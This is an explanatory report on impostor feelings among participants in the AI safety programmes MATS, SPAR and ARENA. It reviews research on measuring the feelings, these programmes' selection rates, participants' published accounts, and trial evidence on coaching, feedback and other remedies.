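# Impostor syndrome among participants in MATS, SPAR and ARENA

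## What impostor feelings are, and how the three programmes work

People with impostor feelings believe, despite evidence of their competence, that they are less able than others think and may be found out. Researchers have found these feelings, popularly called impostor syndrome, among students, doctors and managers. MATS, SPAR and ARENA train people to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. MATS and SPAR pair participants with a mentor, an established researcher who supervises their project. ARENA teaches engineering skills in an in-person course. All three reject most applicants, and some of the people they accept still suspect that they do not belong.

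### Origin and name

The psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes coined the term "impostor phenomenon" in the 1970s. In *Impostor Phenomenon (IP)*, Clance traces the term to counselling sessions at a selective liberal arts college, where students with excellent grades and test scores kept expecting to fail. One reported feeling like an impostor among "all these really bright people". Clance recognised the fear from graduate school, where she had left exams remembering only what she did not know.

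*The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women* (Clance and Imes, 1978) describes more than 150 women with doctorates, professional standing or strong academic records. These women believed that they were not intelligent and had fooled anyone who thought otherwise. Students thought they had been admitted to graduate school because the admissions committee made an error. One professor thought that the selection process must have gone wrong when she got her job. Clance and Imes had not found that repeated successes alone were enough to break the pattern.

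About a third of the women were therapy clients who had come about other problems, and the rest were in discussion groups or classes that the two psychologists ran. This sample can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Clance and Imes also thought the feelings were rarer and weaker in men. Bravata, Watts and colleagues (2019) reviewed 62 studies in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*. Among those that compared the sexes, 16 reported higher rates in women and 17 reported no difference.

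"Syndrome" is a loose word for impostor feelings. In medicine it means a set of symptoms that doctors recognise as belonging together. Clance and Imes did not use the word, and wrote that the women they saw did not fall into "any one diagnostic category". Neither of the two standard manuals of psychiatric diagnosis lists the condition. Bravata and colleagues want it considered for the American manual, so that clinicians have guidance. Brauer (2026) disagrees in *Why we should move beyond treating the Impostor Phenomenon as categorical construct*, arguing that people have these feelings to different degrees, as they do patience, rather than either having the phenomenon or not. Most studies support Brauer's view, finding that scores form a single bell curve with no gap between impostors and everyone else.

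### Discounting

Discounting means explaining away praise or success as luck, politeness or error, so that it does not change one's view of oneself. For example, a supervisor might praise the work of a participant who has a low opinion of their own ability. The participant can keep that opinion by deciding that the supervisor is just being nice. People can discount almost any good news in this way. They may attribute a high grade to luck or generous marking, and a job offer to a CV that makes them look better than they are. If friends admire their mathematics, they may decide that those friends do not know enough mathematics to judge.

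An idea that Clance and Imes borrowed from a 1976 review by Deaux helps explain why the belief lasts. People tend to attribute an expected result to something stable, such as ability, and an unexpected one to something temporary, such as luck or unusual effort. Someone who expects to fail and then succeeds therefore attributes the success to a temporary cause. That gives them no reason to expect success next time, so they still expect to fail.

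Bernard and Stone-Sabali, in *Impostor Syndrome in Graduate School*, describe the result as a cycle. A student worries about a task that other people will judge, and either prepares far too much or puts the work off and then rushes it. The work goes well, and the student feels briefly relieved and is praised. Students who over-prepared credit the extra hours, while those who procrastinated credit luck. Neither group takes the success as a sign of ability, so both start the next task at least as worried as before. In the book's invented example, a first-year student named Serena spends two months reading for one paper and gets a high mark. She then overhears that a classmate did better after starting the day before, and concludes that only the excessive work saved her.

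Discounting a success because it took hard work depends on believing that real ability is fixed and shows without effort. Some of the women Clance and Imes saw had learned at home that bright people do not need to study. One would pretend to be playing if her mother came into the room while she was studying.

Bravata and colleagues summarise a study of 137 American college students taking a midterm examination. Students with high impostor scores expected to do worse than the others and were more anxious beforehand, but their grades did not differ significantly.

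### How researchers measure the feelings

Clance published a questionnaire in 1985, the Clance Impostor Phenomenon Scale, and most researchers still use it. Respondents rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, which gives totals from 20 to 100. One statement is that the respondent sometimes fears others will discover how much knowledge or ability the respondent lacks. Totals up to 40 are commonly read as few impostor feelings, 41 to 60 as moderate, 61 to 80 as frequent, and above 80 as intense. Clance warns people who take the test that the result is not a diagnosis.

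Many studies instead use a single cutoff of 62. It comes from *Measuring the Impostor Phenomenon* (1993), in which Holmes, Kertay and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 62 people (the matching number is a coincidence). Therapists and an interviewer sorted the same people into impostors and non-impostors without seeing their scores. None of the impostors scored below 62, and only one non-impostor scored above it. But the researchers had asked the therapists to refer clear cases, which made the two groups much easier to separate than they would be among people in general.

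Bravata and colleagues found prevalence estimates ranging from 9% to 82%, and most of that spread comes from the choice of questionnaire and cut-off. Moving the line changes the answer even when the people stay the same:

| Sample | Stricter line | Looser line |
|---|---|---|
| 654 Korean Catholics | 24% (62 or above) | 39% (58 or above) |
| 159 South African chiropractors | 26.4% (62 or above) | 66.6% (41 or above) |
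| 459 Austrian college students | 9% ("intense") | 86% (at least "moderate") |

The Korean and Austrian studies are in the review by Bravata and colleagues, and the data on chiropractors come from a more recent survey, *Prevalence of the imposter phenomenon among chiropractors in South Africa*. The 82% at the top of the range is the share of doctoral students who reported "at least low levels" of the feelings, which is a very generous definition.

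Questionnaires also differ in what they count as impostor feelings. *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon*, a review of earlier reviews, compares five of them. One has seven items and covers only feeling like a fraud, while Clance's also covers perfectionism and fear of evaluation, so percentages from the two measure different things.

The cutoff of 62 is also close to the average score, which Brauer found to be 59.3 after pooling 137 samples with 22,552 people. A cutoff that close to the average will put roughly half of almost any group above it, and three recent meta-analyses of medical students and health workers report rates of 49%, 54.3% and 64.5%. Such rates are weak evidence that impostor feelings are unusually common in a profession. Comparing averages works better, and Brauer found nearly identical averages for students and employees, at 59.2 and 59.1.

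The estimate that up to 70% of Americans will experience impostor syndrome at some point is particularly suspect. Bernard and Stone-Sabali repeat it and credit it to a 1985 paper by Matthews and Clance, but Bravata and colleagues list that paper as a description of 41 people seen in private practice, with no prevalence stated.

### Underrating oneself, being a beginner, and being anxious

In everyday use "impostor syndrome" covers at least three conditions, and only one of them fits the definition.

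People underrate themselves when they believe they are less capable than the evidence suggests. For example, a participant may have published good work and have a mentor who wants to keep working with them, but misread this evidence and expect to be exposed as a fraud any day.

A beginner can have an equally low opinion of their skills and be right. Before ARENA's autumn 2025 course, participants rated their skill in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well) at 3.2 out of 10 on average. ARENA considered this a suitable starting point because it looks for strong programmers who have not yet learned the specialised material. As the course went on, some participants noticed more gaps in their knowledge because they had learned enough to see them. Bernard and Stone-Sabali likewise distinguish a low opinion of one's abilities, which may match one's performance,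 from impostor feelings, which conflict with it.

People can be anxious about work, such as giving a talk, without misjudging their ability or thinking that anyone has overestimated them. Holmes and colleagues gave therapists three signs for telling impostor feelings apart from ordinary performance anxiety. The sense of being a phony tends to be chronic, it occurs in someone who is outwardly competent, and it continues after that person has shown they can do the task.

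The three can occur together, and anxiety often accompanies impostor feelings. The Clance scale does little to separate them because it measures feelings and not ability. A newcomer with an accurate view of their inexperience could score quite high. Holmes and colleagues used a self-reported grade average of 3.0 or higher as a rough outside check on their student volunteers, because Clance and Imes had first described the feelings in high achievers. Some participants' doubts may be accurate, which matters for the advice they receive.

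### The three programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time research programme. Its participants, formerly called "scholars" and now "fellows", each work on a project under a mentor. The most recent cohort ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and fellows could apply for a further six to twelve months of funded work, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* announcement. The summer cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement.

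Getting into MATS has become much harder. In winter 2023-24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, or roughly 5%. Applications had grown fivefold while the cohort had about doubled. Applicants that summer went through an automated screen and then a graded review of their research, technical and soft skills. Those who passed applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

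SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote, so its participants, called mentees, can fit it around a degree or a job. Projects last three months and usually take 5 to 20 hours a week. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, on subjects from technical alignment to policy and biosecurity, and did not require research experience. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives acceptance rates for autumn 2025 of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

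ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a taught course rather than a research placement. It runs in person in London for four to five weeks. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning and testing models, and finish with a project of their own. ARENA used a coding test and interviews to select 31 people from about 280 applications (11%) for its sixth course, in autumn 2025. Of those selected, 27 took part. The seventh course, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants by ARENA's count.

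### Why selection can work both ways

Acceptance into one of these programmes is evidence of ability. MATS fellows in summer 2026 had passed several rounds of review, the last by a mentor choosing someone for their own project. MATS has also said that it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. If its selection follows that preference, most of its mistakes should be rejections of strong applicants. That is evidence against a fellow's suspicion that they were admitted by mistake, which Clance and Imes's students also had.

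Acceptance is weak evidence that a participant is better than the applicants who were rejected. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. A participant who puts their place down to luck may therefore be partly right, but being lucky in a choice between strong candidates doesn't make them a weak one.

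Acceptance also changes whom a person compares themselves with. If MATS had ranked its 2,210 summer applicants in a single list and taken the top 120, the applicant in 100th place would have beaten more than 95% of the field, then started the programme with 99 of their 119 peers ahead of them. Real selection is messier because each mentor wants different skills, but coding tests from winter 2023-24 show a similar pattern. Of the applicants who took the test, 15% got full marks, compared with 40% of those accepted, so a perfect score stood out less inside the cohort.

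The standard of comparison also differs between programmes. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone who feels junior at MATS may be senior enough to supervise at SPAR.

Bernard and Stone-Sabali think graduate school produces impostor feelings partly because students compare themselves with their classmates and readily make assumptions about those who arrive with impressive jobs or extra degrees. Participants in these programmes are at least as varied as graduate students. ARENA's autumn 2025 course had software engineers, doctoral students, data scientists and a cybersecurity specialist, aged from 18 to 53, and they did exercises in pairs. A participant could easily find that an engineer wrote better code and a doctoral student knew more mathematics, even if neither was better than the participant at both.

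## What participants have written about feeling underqualified

Few participants have written publicly about doubting whether they belong in these programmes, and the posts that come closest are mainly about other things. Boyd Kane wrote a practical guide for future MATS participants, James Chua wrote about soft skills learned at MATS, and an engineer who posts as Deco wrote updates on a career change. Kane and Chua do not report impostor feelings, but their posts describe situations in which such feelings could easily arise.

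### Arriving with little experience

Kane took part in MATS from January to March 2026 with no earlier experience of AI safety research. Kane had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a well-regarded conference, and had never used a GPU, the kind of chip researchers use to train and run AI models. Kane's home is Cape Town, and probably no more than ten people in South Africa work on AI safety.

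Kane's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Every Thursday, Kane and a teammate met them for just under an hour to present the past week's experiments and plan the next ones. Kane valued the precise feedback but found it "often a little soul-crushing" to realise that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The mentors also kept encouraging the pair to be faster and more ambitious, when Kane had thought the two of them were already fast and ambitious.

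These reviews lowered Kane's opinion of Kane's own work by supplying evidence, whereas impostor feelings persist despite the evidence. Kane also responded by working differently. At first Kane ran experiments overnight, for eight hours on two GPUs, then realised that 32 GPUs could do the same computing in half an hour. After the main programme, Kane and a co-author submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Kane continued into the extension phase.

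Kane comes closer to self-doubt when writing about MATS's operations staff, who dealt with requests for anything from a different monitor to printer ink. Kane didn't feel "worth this much effort" and frequently felt guilty of abusing their help, although the staff had promised to speak up if a request went too far. Kane does not describe a fear of being found out, and both remarks, which come in passages praising the staff, may express embarrassment at so much help more than doubt about ability.

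Deco's inexperience showed in pair programming, where two people work on the same code. *Deco's quick takes* describes a summer spent at ARBOx, a bootcamp in Oxford, and then studying ARENA's materials alone. Deco had worked mainly as an iOS engineer and was on a career break after being made redundant. According to *Apply for ARBOx4*, a call for applications, ARBOx teaches a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus, with lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon.

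Deco was often the weaker partner at the ARENA bootcamp. Other participants had studied deep learning as postgraduates or worked in machine learning, while Deco was trying to remember basic syntax in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Deco's partners were patient, and Deco learned more from them than from struggling alone. Afterwards, Deco chose to spend four weeks on the fundamentals instead of trying to match ARENA's pace.

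Deco's account includes the lesson that imposter syndrome is "data, not truth", but that may not be Deco's own wording. Deco wrote a quick draft, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to edit it, and posted the edited version with a link to the draft.

The events in the edited version are probably accurate, since Deco chose to publish it. But Claude may have added the term "imposter syndrome", which also appears in the edit's title, and it does not fit the events very well. Deco did have less experience than the partners, and nothing in the account suggests that they believed otherwise. By the definition used here, Deco was a beginner with a fairly accurate view of the gap.

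Deco's update from the autumn supports that reading. After a week of preparation, Deco did much worse than expected on coding tests for two fellowships, and attributed this to being fairly new to Python and making mistakes when working quickly. The students with high impostor scores in the midterm study, by contrast, expected too little of themselves. Deco does not mention impostor syndrome in the update.

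James Lester, president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, thinks that much of ARBOx's value comes from giving participants confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and that studying ARENA's materials alone is unlikely to do the same. Lester bases this on surveys and private anecdotes. Deco's account is consistent with this view, describing the company of 19 other learners as inspiring and solitary study as isolating.

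### Misjudging one's peers

Kane first wrote that most MATS participants worked 10 to 12 hours each weekday, sometimes 14, and probably another two to eight hours at the weekend. That makes 50 to 60 hours on weekdays alone. A participant who worked 45 hours a week and believed this estimate would conclude that most of the cohort was working much harder.

Kane later added a footnote saying that most participants Kane had since talked to disagreed with the estimate and said Kane had been working longer hours than average.

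Kane made this mistake despite having chatted with nearly every participant based in Berkeley by the third week, as part of a goal to meet them all. Kane could learn little from a short chat about how long someone worked. One likely explanation for the mistake is that Kane, who usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, saw the others who worked late but not those who had already stopped for the day.

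The correction is informal too. Nobody seems to have recorded the cohort's hours, and the participants who disagreed knew their own hours better than other people's. The correction is still better evidence than the first estimate because it draws on what several people said about themselves.

This mistake made Kane's long days seem normal. Someone who worked less could make the same mistake and see their ordinary week as a lack of commitment. Bernard and Stone-Sabali think that assumptions like this about classmates contribute to impostor feelings in graduate school. Kane found the error by asking people, but a participant who already feels inadequate may be reluctant to ask.

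Kane's description of the most driven people at MATS needs similar caution. Kane thought many of them, especially the mentors from Anthropic, were in "war mode", meaning endlessly motivated to work and less interested in anything else. Kane was not sure everyone would agree, and one reader doubted that anyone could keep it up for years. Participants see busy mentors mostly in meetings and messages about research, so they have little chance to see how those mentors spend the rest of their time.

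### Rejection and acceptance

Chua quit a job as a machine learning engineer to join MATS in summer 2023. Before that, Chua had applied for alignment-related jobs and every organisation had said no, although a few applications had passed the first CV screening. Chua had no publications and struggled to see how someone outside academia would get the chance to write a paper.

At MATS, Ethan Perez mentored Chua on a project about how well a language model's written reasoning reveals the way it reaches its answers. Chua had to present slides at weekly meetings. Chua described the early ones as "quite poor", but they improved over time, and showing them to other participants before the meeting helped. Chua also learned to predict which experiments Perez would want to see next. Chua stayed on through the extension phase until about March 2024 and co-wrote a paper for submission to a conference.

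Chua thought that the paper showed an ability to do research and would improve the chances of getting hired. Chua gives Perez and the co-authors plenty of credit, for research direction and for coding skills, whereas someone who discounted their own achievements would have credited the paper entirely to them. Chua does not tell this as a story about overcoming impostor syndrome.

Chua procrastinated, like some of the students in Bernard and Stone-Sabali's cycle, but for a different reason. Part of Chua wanted to do the task and another part thought it was dumb. Coaching from MATS staff helped Chua work through internal conflicts like this. Because people procrastinate for different reasons, procrastination is weak evidence of impostor feelings unless the person says why they do it.

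Rejected applicants often have little information about how close they came. Deco, whose surname is McKenna, never got into SPAR, and later reported the following figures for SPAR projects and other fellowships:

| Place applied for | Accepted | Applicants | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SPAR project | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Another SPAR project | 6 | 75 | 8% |
| One fellowship | 20 | 140 | 14% |
| Another fellowship | 15 | 170 | 9% |

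Organisers told McKenna the number of applicants only with offers, never with rejections. McKenna thinks sharing these numbers with rejected applicants would probably stop some of them from leaving the field. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because rejection from a project that takes one applicant in 50 is weak evidence about ability. One person who went through several MATS interviews began to see rejections after decent interviews as normal, because each mentor could take only a handful of people, and found the interviews less stressful.

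McKenna stopped applying for new fellowships, at least for a time. The reasons McKenna gave were mostly about time and enjoyment. Applications were taking up a career break meant for trying out different kinds of work, and writing essays about research papers had mostly been unpleasant. The poor test results may also have played a part, but people can decide that research is wrong for them without thinking they are incapable of it.

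Some participants get in and later conclude that they were not ready. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Jay Bailey describes taking part in MATS, then called SERI MATS. Bailey had aimed to get into the programme, and thinks in hindsight that the aim should have been to do good research in a particular subfield. Bailey recommends MATS to people who have a clear idea of what they want to do in alignment, and admits to not having had one.

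Bailey describes spending most of the first year "flailing around" and making mistakes. Bailey eventually found suitable work, and met the collaborator on the next project in an office that MATS had encouraged participants to visit. The problem was the lack of a research goal, which a selection process can miss even when it judges an applicant's ability correctly. Bailey does not describe a fear of being exposed as unqualified.

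### Turning down a place

The clearest report of self-doubt affecting a decision is second-hand. In 2026, a facilitator of a technical course at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, wrote about meeting people who had been accepted to a fellowship for the first time. Some thought they might not be skilled enough yet and seriously considered turning down the place to study alone. The facilitator called this impostor syndrome and advised them to trust the selectors.

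The facilitator does not give the number of people, name the fellowships or say whether anyone declined. It is also unclear whether these people underestimated their skills. The organisers' decision to accept them is evidence that they did, but Bailey's experience suggests that some people would benefit from waiting until they know what they want to work on.

People who decline a place and study alone would find it harder to discover if their doubts were mistaken. The facilitator points out that people who work alone usually get feedback only when they try to publish or show a friend a draft, whereas fellows meet their mentor at least once a week. Those who decline would also miss seeing their peers struggle with the same material.

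A writer at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who was not in any of the three programmes, has described a milder version of this. As a research assistant, the writer put off showing drafts to a supervisor for months, and so missed his feedback early on, when it would have been most useful. Later, at 80,000 Hours, the writer avoided writing articles for fear of being "outed as a bad writer". This fear of exposure is missing from Kane's and Chua's accounts.

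### What personal posts cannot show

No SPAR or ARENA participant seems to have published an account of impostor feelings. SPAR described its spring 2026 round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. ARENA is much smaller, with 26 in-person participants in its eighth course, in May and June 2026. One possible reason is that SPAR's mentees compare themselves with one another less because they work remotely and part-time. Another is that they have just as many doubts but feel that a part-time project does not call for a long public post.

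The posts cannot show how common the feelings are in any of the programmes. MATS (2023) counted 60 participants in Chua's cohort, and one person's account is little evidence about the other 59. Collecting more posts would not solve this, because people choose whether to write. Someone who has struggled with impostor feelings might write to help others, while someone else might stay silent for fear that future mentors and employers could read the post and conclude that they are underqualified.

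People who had a bad time are probably missing from these accounts as well. Kane and Chua both finished the main programme and went on to the extension phase, and Bailey found work in the field. Participants who left early have less reason to write a guide for the next cohort, and people who declined a place have no experience of the programme to describe. Those who do write usually know how things turned out, so their earlier doubts may seem smaller or more useful to them than they did at the time.

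None of these accounts includes an independent view of the author's ability, such as a mentor's, so even when a post is frank, readers can't tell impostor feelings from an accurate sense of inexperience. Other participants checked Kane's estimate of working hours, but such checks on claims about the cohort are rare.

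## The advice participants are given, and whether it works

Most advice on impostor feelings assumes that the doubts are mistaken, which makes it hard to apply for participants who can't tell whether theirs are. In AI safety the advice comes mainly from blog posts by a therapist, a course facilitator and people who have had the feelings themselves. The controlled trials were mostly in medicine, and none of those described below involved AI safety researchers.

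### Comparing oneself with one's own past

In *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, a psychotherapist who works with people in the field describes Ezra, an invented fellow at a major AI governance organisation who has a new master's degree in public policy. Most of his peers there went to universities like Harvard or Cambridge. In his first meeting he has ideas but keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid. His project is on AI regulation in China, which is new to him, but he doesn't ask his supervisor questions in case they make him look underqualified. Instead he works 80 hours a week, searching for answers online and checking everything three times. After presenting his results, he studies his colleagues' faces. When his supervisor says "Good job", he thinks the supervisor is just being polite.

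The therapist thinks Ezra is aiming at something he can't control. He can influence his colleagues' opinions but can never be certain that they are satisfied, so no amount of work seems enough. The therapist suggests that he pay attention to his skills instead and keep a journal of them. Ezra might notice that in the past month he has become much better at spotting research papers weakened by small samples, poor statistics or conflicts of interest. He can judge that for himself without relying on his colleagues' reactions. The therapist also suggests meditation, because worrying about an audience takes attention away from the work, and warns that a habit of many years won't disappear in a week.

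A journal can show that Ezra is improving, but not that he is good enough. People can improve every week and still lack a skill that their project needs. Ezra would also be judging his own work, and someone who explains away a supervisor's praise can explain away a diary entry too. Nor would a journal address his most time-consuming habit, which is searching for many hours when a few questions to his supervisor might be enough.

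The closest trial is by Zanchetta, Junker and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming the Fear That Haunts Your Success*. They randomly assigned 103 trainees at two German sensor companies, with an average age of 18, to one-to-one coaching, group training or no help. The coaching and the training each took three two-hour sessions, two weeks apart. Coached trainees discussed their abilities and how they explained success and failure, asked colleagues about their strengths, and wrote themselves a letter about their progress. The table gives average scores on the Clance scale, converted to its usual range:

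| Group | Before | Just after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 45 | 39 | 36 |
| Group training | 45 | 42 | 42 |
| No help | 45 | 47 | 44 |

Five weeks after the sessions ended, coaching had a large advantage over no help, about one standard deviation (d = 1.02). The group training had helped at first, but by then its advantage was small (d = 0.21) and no longer statistically significant. The coaches were psychology students with about 220 hours of coaching training, so this kind of help may not require a therapist. But the trainees' impostor feelings were fairly mild at the start, so the trial can't show what coaching would do for someone with a score of 85.

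When the sessions ended, coached trainees were less afraid of being judged badly, and this accounted statistically for about a quarter of the coaching's effect five weeks later. They were also more inclined to credit themselves for successes, but that did not help explain their lower scores. Both findings fit the therapist's view that Ezra's main trouble is worrying about what others think.

The trial offers much less support for keeping a journal. The coaches were to post the letters six months after the coaching ended, long after the last questionnaire, so the researchers could not measure the effect of reading them. *Factors associated with the mental health of early‐career dementia researchers* (2026) lists journaling among possible remedies, but adds that good research is still needed to find out which work best.

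### Trusting the selectors

The BlueDot facilitator tells people who feel unready for a fellowship that the organisers think they are ready, and that a mistake would be the organisers' problem. 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome* (April 2022) similarly advises employees that deciding whether they meet the standard is someone else's job. This makes sense because selectors have seen many more applicants than the doubtful participant has, and because someone with impostor feelings is a poor judge of their own ability.

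However, selectors are not very consistent. Nathaniel Monson, commenting on johnswentworth's *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), cites an experiment that NeurIPS ran on its own reviewing in 2021. When one panel picked out a paper for special attention, a similar panel was more likely than not to reject it. Another commenter found reviewers much more predictable and had correctly guessed nearly all the decisions on about ten papers. Choosing people for a programme is different from choosing papers, so the NeurIPS figure does not apply there. But a different group of MATS mentors would probably have picked a somewhat different cohort from the same applicants.

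A mistaken acceptance can harm the participant too, perhaps more than the organisers, so the facilitator is wrong to call it only the organisers' problem. Chua left a job to join MATS, whereas a SPAR mentee whose project goes badly usually loses only some evenings and weekends. The facilitator does recognise that fellowships can disappoint people, and blames a bad fit with the mentor, team or topic. Selectors can miss a bad fit, as Bailey's experience suggests. Someone unsure about accepting a place could ask the mentor what the project will involve, which is easier to answer than whether they deserve to be there.

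A mistaken acceptance may also take a place from another applicant. A commenter on Julia Wise's post *Countering imposter syndrome* says this is the only case in which people should worry about seeming more competent than they are, and that even then they should compare themselves with the people who were turned down, not with their colleagues. Participants can hardly make that comparison, because they have not seen the other applications. The selectors have, so this worry is a reason to leave the decision to them.

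Nobody seems to have run a trial of telling people to trust the selectors.

### Asking for honest feedback, or seeing a therapist

The 80,000 Hours writer explained away every success, attributing a prestigious internship to meeting the right person and a university award to professors who thought the writer was "nice". A therapist used cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, to show how the writer's precautions kept the impostor belief going. For example, the writer worked very long hours without telling colleagues, and could then credit any praise to the hours.

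Together they planned "experiments" in which the writer dropped one precaution at a time. The writer would share an early outline, remove unnecessary caveats from a report, tell a manager exactly how long a task had taken, or ask for explicitly negative feedback. When told how long tasks took, the manager never showed the contempt the writer had feared. But the manager did have substantial criticisms of the writer's research ability, which were painful to hear. The writer learned from the feedback that they were not a fraud but did have a real weakness, and came to think of themselves as a "good but not phenomenal" researcher who was very good at project management and data analysis.

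Criticism can make praise easier to believe. Ezra can dismiss "Good job" as politeness, but he would find that harder if the same supervisor had told him last week that his second section made no sense. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, noticed another benefit. The supervisor's comments usually matched the writer's calm assessment of the week rather than the panicked one, which made the calm one easier to trust. The comments helped in this way even when the writer later repeated the mistakes.

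Asking a mentor for criticism carries a risk at MATS, because the mentor's endorsement helps determine who continues into the extension phase. A participant might reasonably prefer not to show that person weak work. But the later a mentor sees a problem, the less they can do about it, and week eight leaves much less time than week two. Chua's habit of showing slides to other participants before the weekly meeting is an easy way to get some criticism early.

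The best test of regular feedback is a small study, *Daily debriefings, burnout, and impostor phenomenon in anaesthesiology trainees and supervisors* (Gérard, Lagios and colleagues, 2026). It followed 29 trainees at a Brussels hospital for 12 weeks. In two units, supervisors were to spend five to ten minutes at the end of each day telling their trainee what they had observed and asking open questions about the trainee's reasoning, difficulties and feelings. Two other units carried on as usual.

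Clance scores fell by a median of 3 points among the 17 trainees offered debriefings and rose by 1 among the other 12. The researchers estimate the typical difference between the groups at 6.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 16. They could not assign trainees at random because the rota was already fixed, so differences between the units may explain some of the result. A friendly daily chat might have helped as much as the structured feedback. Nobody measured the trainees again after the 12 weeks.

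Therapy for impostor feelings has even less evidence behind it. The psychotherapy studies that *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon* lists are all case reports, two of them from before 1990. The 80,000 Hours writer was also having therapy for depression and anxiety, and some of the improvement may have come from those conditions easing. A participant who is depressed or very anxious has good reason to seek help, whether or not it changes their impostor feelings.

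### Accepting that struggle is normal

One reader of the therapist's essay said the best advice they had heard about impostor syndrome was that nobody is qualified to do truly cutting-edge work. Another pointed out that anyone who joins a group of capable people from several fields will keep meeting people who know things they don't. On this view, being confused or outclassed is an ordinary part of research and is little evidence of whether someone belongs. *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon* mentions two nursing studies in which people were relieved to learn that impostor feelings are common.

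John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, thinks the usual form of this reassurance, "nobody knows what they're doing", comforts people but isn't true. Nobody understands their field perfectly, but some people understand it much better than others.

Reassurance about research in general also can't replace feedback on one person's work. If a mentor explains why an experiment could never have worked, the participant can avoid that mistake next time. Hearing only that most experiments fail wouldn't show them what to change. Kane's mentors gave specific feedback of this kind. If they had only said that everyone's experiments are slow, Kane might have gone on running them overnight.

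There is some evidence that hearing about other people's difficulties helps. It comes from Better Together, a four-month online coaching programme for doctors. Participants can join several group calls a week, ask for anonymous written coaching and work through weekly lessons. A pilot trial with women training as doctors, *Effect of a Novel Online Group-Coaching Program to Reduce Burnout* (2022), measured impostor scores on a scale from 0 to 8. Scores fell by 1.16 points with coaching and rose by 0.11 without it.

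*Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees* (Mann, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, much larger trial, with 1,017 women at 26 institutions. Impostor syndrome scores fell by 1.43 points in the coached group and 0.15 in the control group. The researchers suspect that the programme worked better than in the pilot partly because participants from across the country made one another's problems seem normal. They did not test this, and could not measure how much of the coaching each participant used.

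Only 30% of the coached group answered the final survey, compared with 51% of the control group. If people who disliked the coaching were more likely to stop answering, the result is too favourable. The researchers got similar results when they estimated the missing scores and when they assumed that non-respondents had not changed, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. They did not measure anyone after the programme ended, and two of them had developed it.

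The programme did not clearly help medical students. Mann, Fainstad and colleagues (2025), in *Medical students*, randomised 390 students at seven American schools and found a statistically insignificant difference of 0.36 points. Only 35 of the 197 students offered coaching answered the final survey, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had also adapted the lessons from ones written for doctors, changing the examples but keeping the weekly themes. MATS or SPAR could not assume that a programme designed for another group would work for their participants.

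Another approach is to teach self-compassion, which means treating one's own failures as kindly as a friend's. *Effects of a brief self-compassion intervention for college students with impostor phenomenon* (2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 227 students at an American university to a four-week programme or to no help. The programme had a significant effect. The result is more encouraging for participants who are harsh with themselves than for those who only need to hear that research is hard.

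### What the trials leave untested

One-to-one coaching has the strongest result, but that result comes from a single trial of 103 people. The coaching combined goals, feedback from colleagues, discussion of mistakes and a letter, so it is unclear which part helped. Better Together also combines several components. No controlled trial described here tested a progress journal, reassurance that struggle is normal, or cognitive behavioural therapy on its own, and the study of daily debriefings was not randomised.

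The wider literature does not fill these gaps. *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon* found 30 studies of ways to reduce impostor feelings and counted only five as randomised trials. The studies' methods and questionnaires varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. All 30 tried to change the individual rather than the workplace. *Educational interventions for imposter phenomenon in healthcare* (2024) found that few studies followed people for long after the help ended. Even the five weeks in the German trial are shorter than a MATS cohort.

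### When the doubts may be correct

johnswentworth goes further than rejecting false comfort, and argues that impostor syndrome is "actually correct, in most cases". The post compares Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for work on deep learning, with the median person in machine learning. Bengio has a model of the field, meaning a view of which questions matter, what the main obstacles are and roughly how things work. The median person, as Wentworth sees it, installs some software, adjusts it and hopes for the best. Such people feel that they are only acting the part of an expert because they are.

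In the comments, Wentworth gives an example of the difference. Training a neural network is like searching a landscape for its lowest point. If the training fails, one researcher may guess that it is stuck in a small dip, and can do little with that idea except start again somewhere else. Another may guess that it is moving slowly along the bottom of a long, narrow valley. That researcher can measure the valley's shape, try a method suited to narrow valleys, and check whether the steps are bouncing from side to side. If the guess is right, all three tests should agree. Either guess may be wrong, but the second researcher will learn more from testing theirs.

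Wentworth accepts that people without such models may be as skilled as most of their colleagues, and may even make most of the progress in some fields. The harm comes from pretending to have them, because keeping up appearances leaves little time to learn. Wentworth advises people to treat learning as their main job, to say openly when they are still building a model, and to investigate a mysterious failure until the cause is clear.

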